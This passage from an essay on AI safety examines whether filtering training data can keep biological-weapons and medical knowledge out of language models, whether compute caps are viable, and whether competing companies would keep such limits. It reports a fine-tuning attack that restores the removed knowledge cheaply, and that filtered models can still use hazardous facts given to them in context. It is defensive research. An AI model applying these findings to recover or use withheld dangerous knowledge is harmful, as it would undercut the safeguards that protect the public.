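If a model never learns something dangerous, it can't reveal it, however cleverly somebody asks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could keep one kind of knowledge out of a model while leaving the rest. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the training data for some of them.

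To build their filters, the researchers had another language model list key terms from 24,453 papers on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training run and 9% in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter was the same in the main run, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept nearly half. Each of their filters used less than 1% as much computation as the training run.

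They then tested the models on facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version, in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25% on both new versions.

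| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because models can learn tricks for picking likely options. Their general ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so that average isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

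O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models withstood about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But that attack took only 17 hours on two chips and, by the rule of six, about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a 2,500th of the original training compute. The researchers accept that an attacker could easily train for longer, and think collecting good data might be the harder part.

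The filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them. They did well on the questions when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the same problem for models that can search the internet. This is less worrying for facts that a person could look up just as easily, but more worrying if the model can combine them in ways the person could not.

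In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how large a cut in compute would have the same effect as filtering training data. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a safe stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. When they filtered out individual tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering out whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 30.

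At 20 tokens per parameter, training the largest model took about 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP. To make a model equally bad at medicine with a cap on compute, a developer would have to stop at

3.9 × 10^20 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP

which is enough for a model with only about 20 million parameters. That model would be poor at everything. Rathi and Radford's filtered model did slightly worse at biology, and no worse at subjects further from medicine. The smallest model they trained had 61 million parameters, so they appear to have reached the figure of 7,000 by extending their results to smaller models. Even so, the contrast with a cap on size is very large.

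Filtering can therefore make a cap workable where none was before, because it can change D and T, which a hardware cap does not. Suppose a job needs a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP (T), but danger begins at 10^24 (D) because of what the model learns about viruses. Since D is below T, any cap that allows the useful model also allows a dangerous one. If a filter raises D thirtyfold and increases T by 50%, D becomes 3 × 10^25 and T becomes 6 × 10^24, so the developer can train a useful model below D.

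How much T rises depends on how close the job is to the hazard. A filter aimed at biological weapons probably won't affect a model that writes software, but it could be a serious problem for the antibiotics laboratory, whose model has to know how bacteria cause disease.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrower scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. It leaves open whether filtering can separate closely connected abilities, such as attacking and defending computers. So filtering is least proven for the ability that made Astra dangerous. Filtering also seems unlikely to remove planning, which models can learn from almost every kind of ordinary text.

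These experiments used small models. O'Brien and colleagues' training runs each took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thirtieth of MIRI's proposed cap, and their models were weaker than other open models of the same size. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the data that remains, as Bostrom expected a superintelligence to do. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging, but their largest model was far too small to test whether a much more capable model could do this.

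### Whether owners would keep the cap

Even a cap between T and D protects people only while the system's owner leaves it in place. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky asked what anyone would do with an AI weakened in all these ways, and said that if a rock could save the world, he could build "a very safe rock."

Competition can make a useful system seem inadequate. Suppose the laboratory's capped system takes a year to design an antibiotic, and a rival's uncapped system takes a month. The capped system is still able to design the antibiotic, but its owner may lose customers to the rival. In practice, T then depends on what competitors offer, and each company that raises its cap puts pressure on the others to do the same. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that there is no visible way for everyone to retreat to safe, weak systems.

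Companies may also want more than tools. Aguirre writes that they see AGI as a way to replace workers and capture much of the roughly $100 trillion the world economy produces each year. He expects that under a cap they would work on better and more specialised small systems. That is plausible if the cap applies to all of them, because no company would lose customers to an uncapped rival. If only one company accepts the cap, it has a strong reason to remove it.

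OpenAI's recent releases show how demand affects limits on use. In August 2026, three days after delaying Astra, it released the less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* argues that this wasn't a reversal and notes that only vetted users could get the new model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* explains that the company offers such models because defenders have little time to prepare before attackers get similar tools.

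In November, nine weeks after Astra's first release, OpenAI announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* a model trained to find flaws that attackers could exploit and to stay within limits set by the researchers using it. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as an Astra model. OpenAI had always planned to give more defenders access, so the release didn't break a promise. But many customers had good reason to want the ability OpenAI had restricted.

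Few customers need a model that knows how to make a biological weapon, so a company that filters out this knowledge loses little revenue. It would also have to train the model further to put the knowledge back. Competing companies are therefore more likely to keep this kind of limit than a cap on size, which makes a model worse at everything customers pay for.
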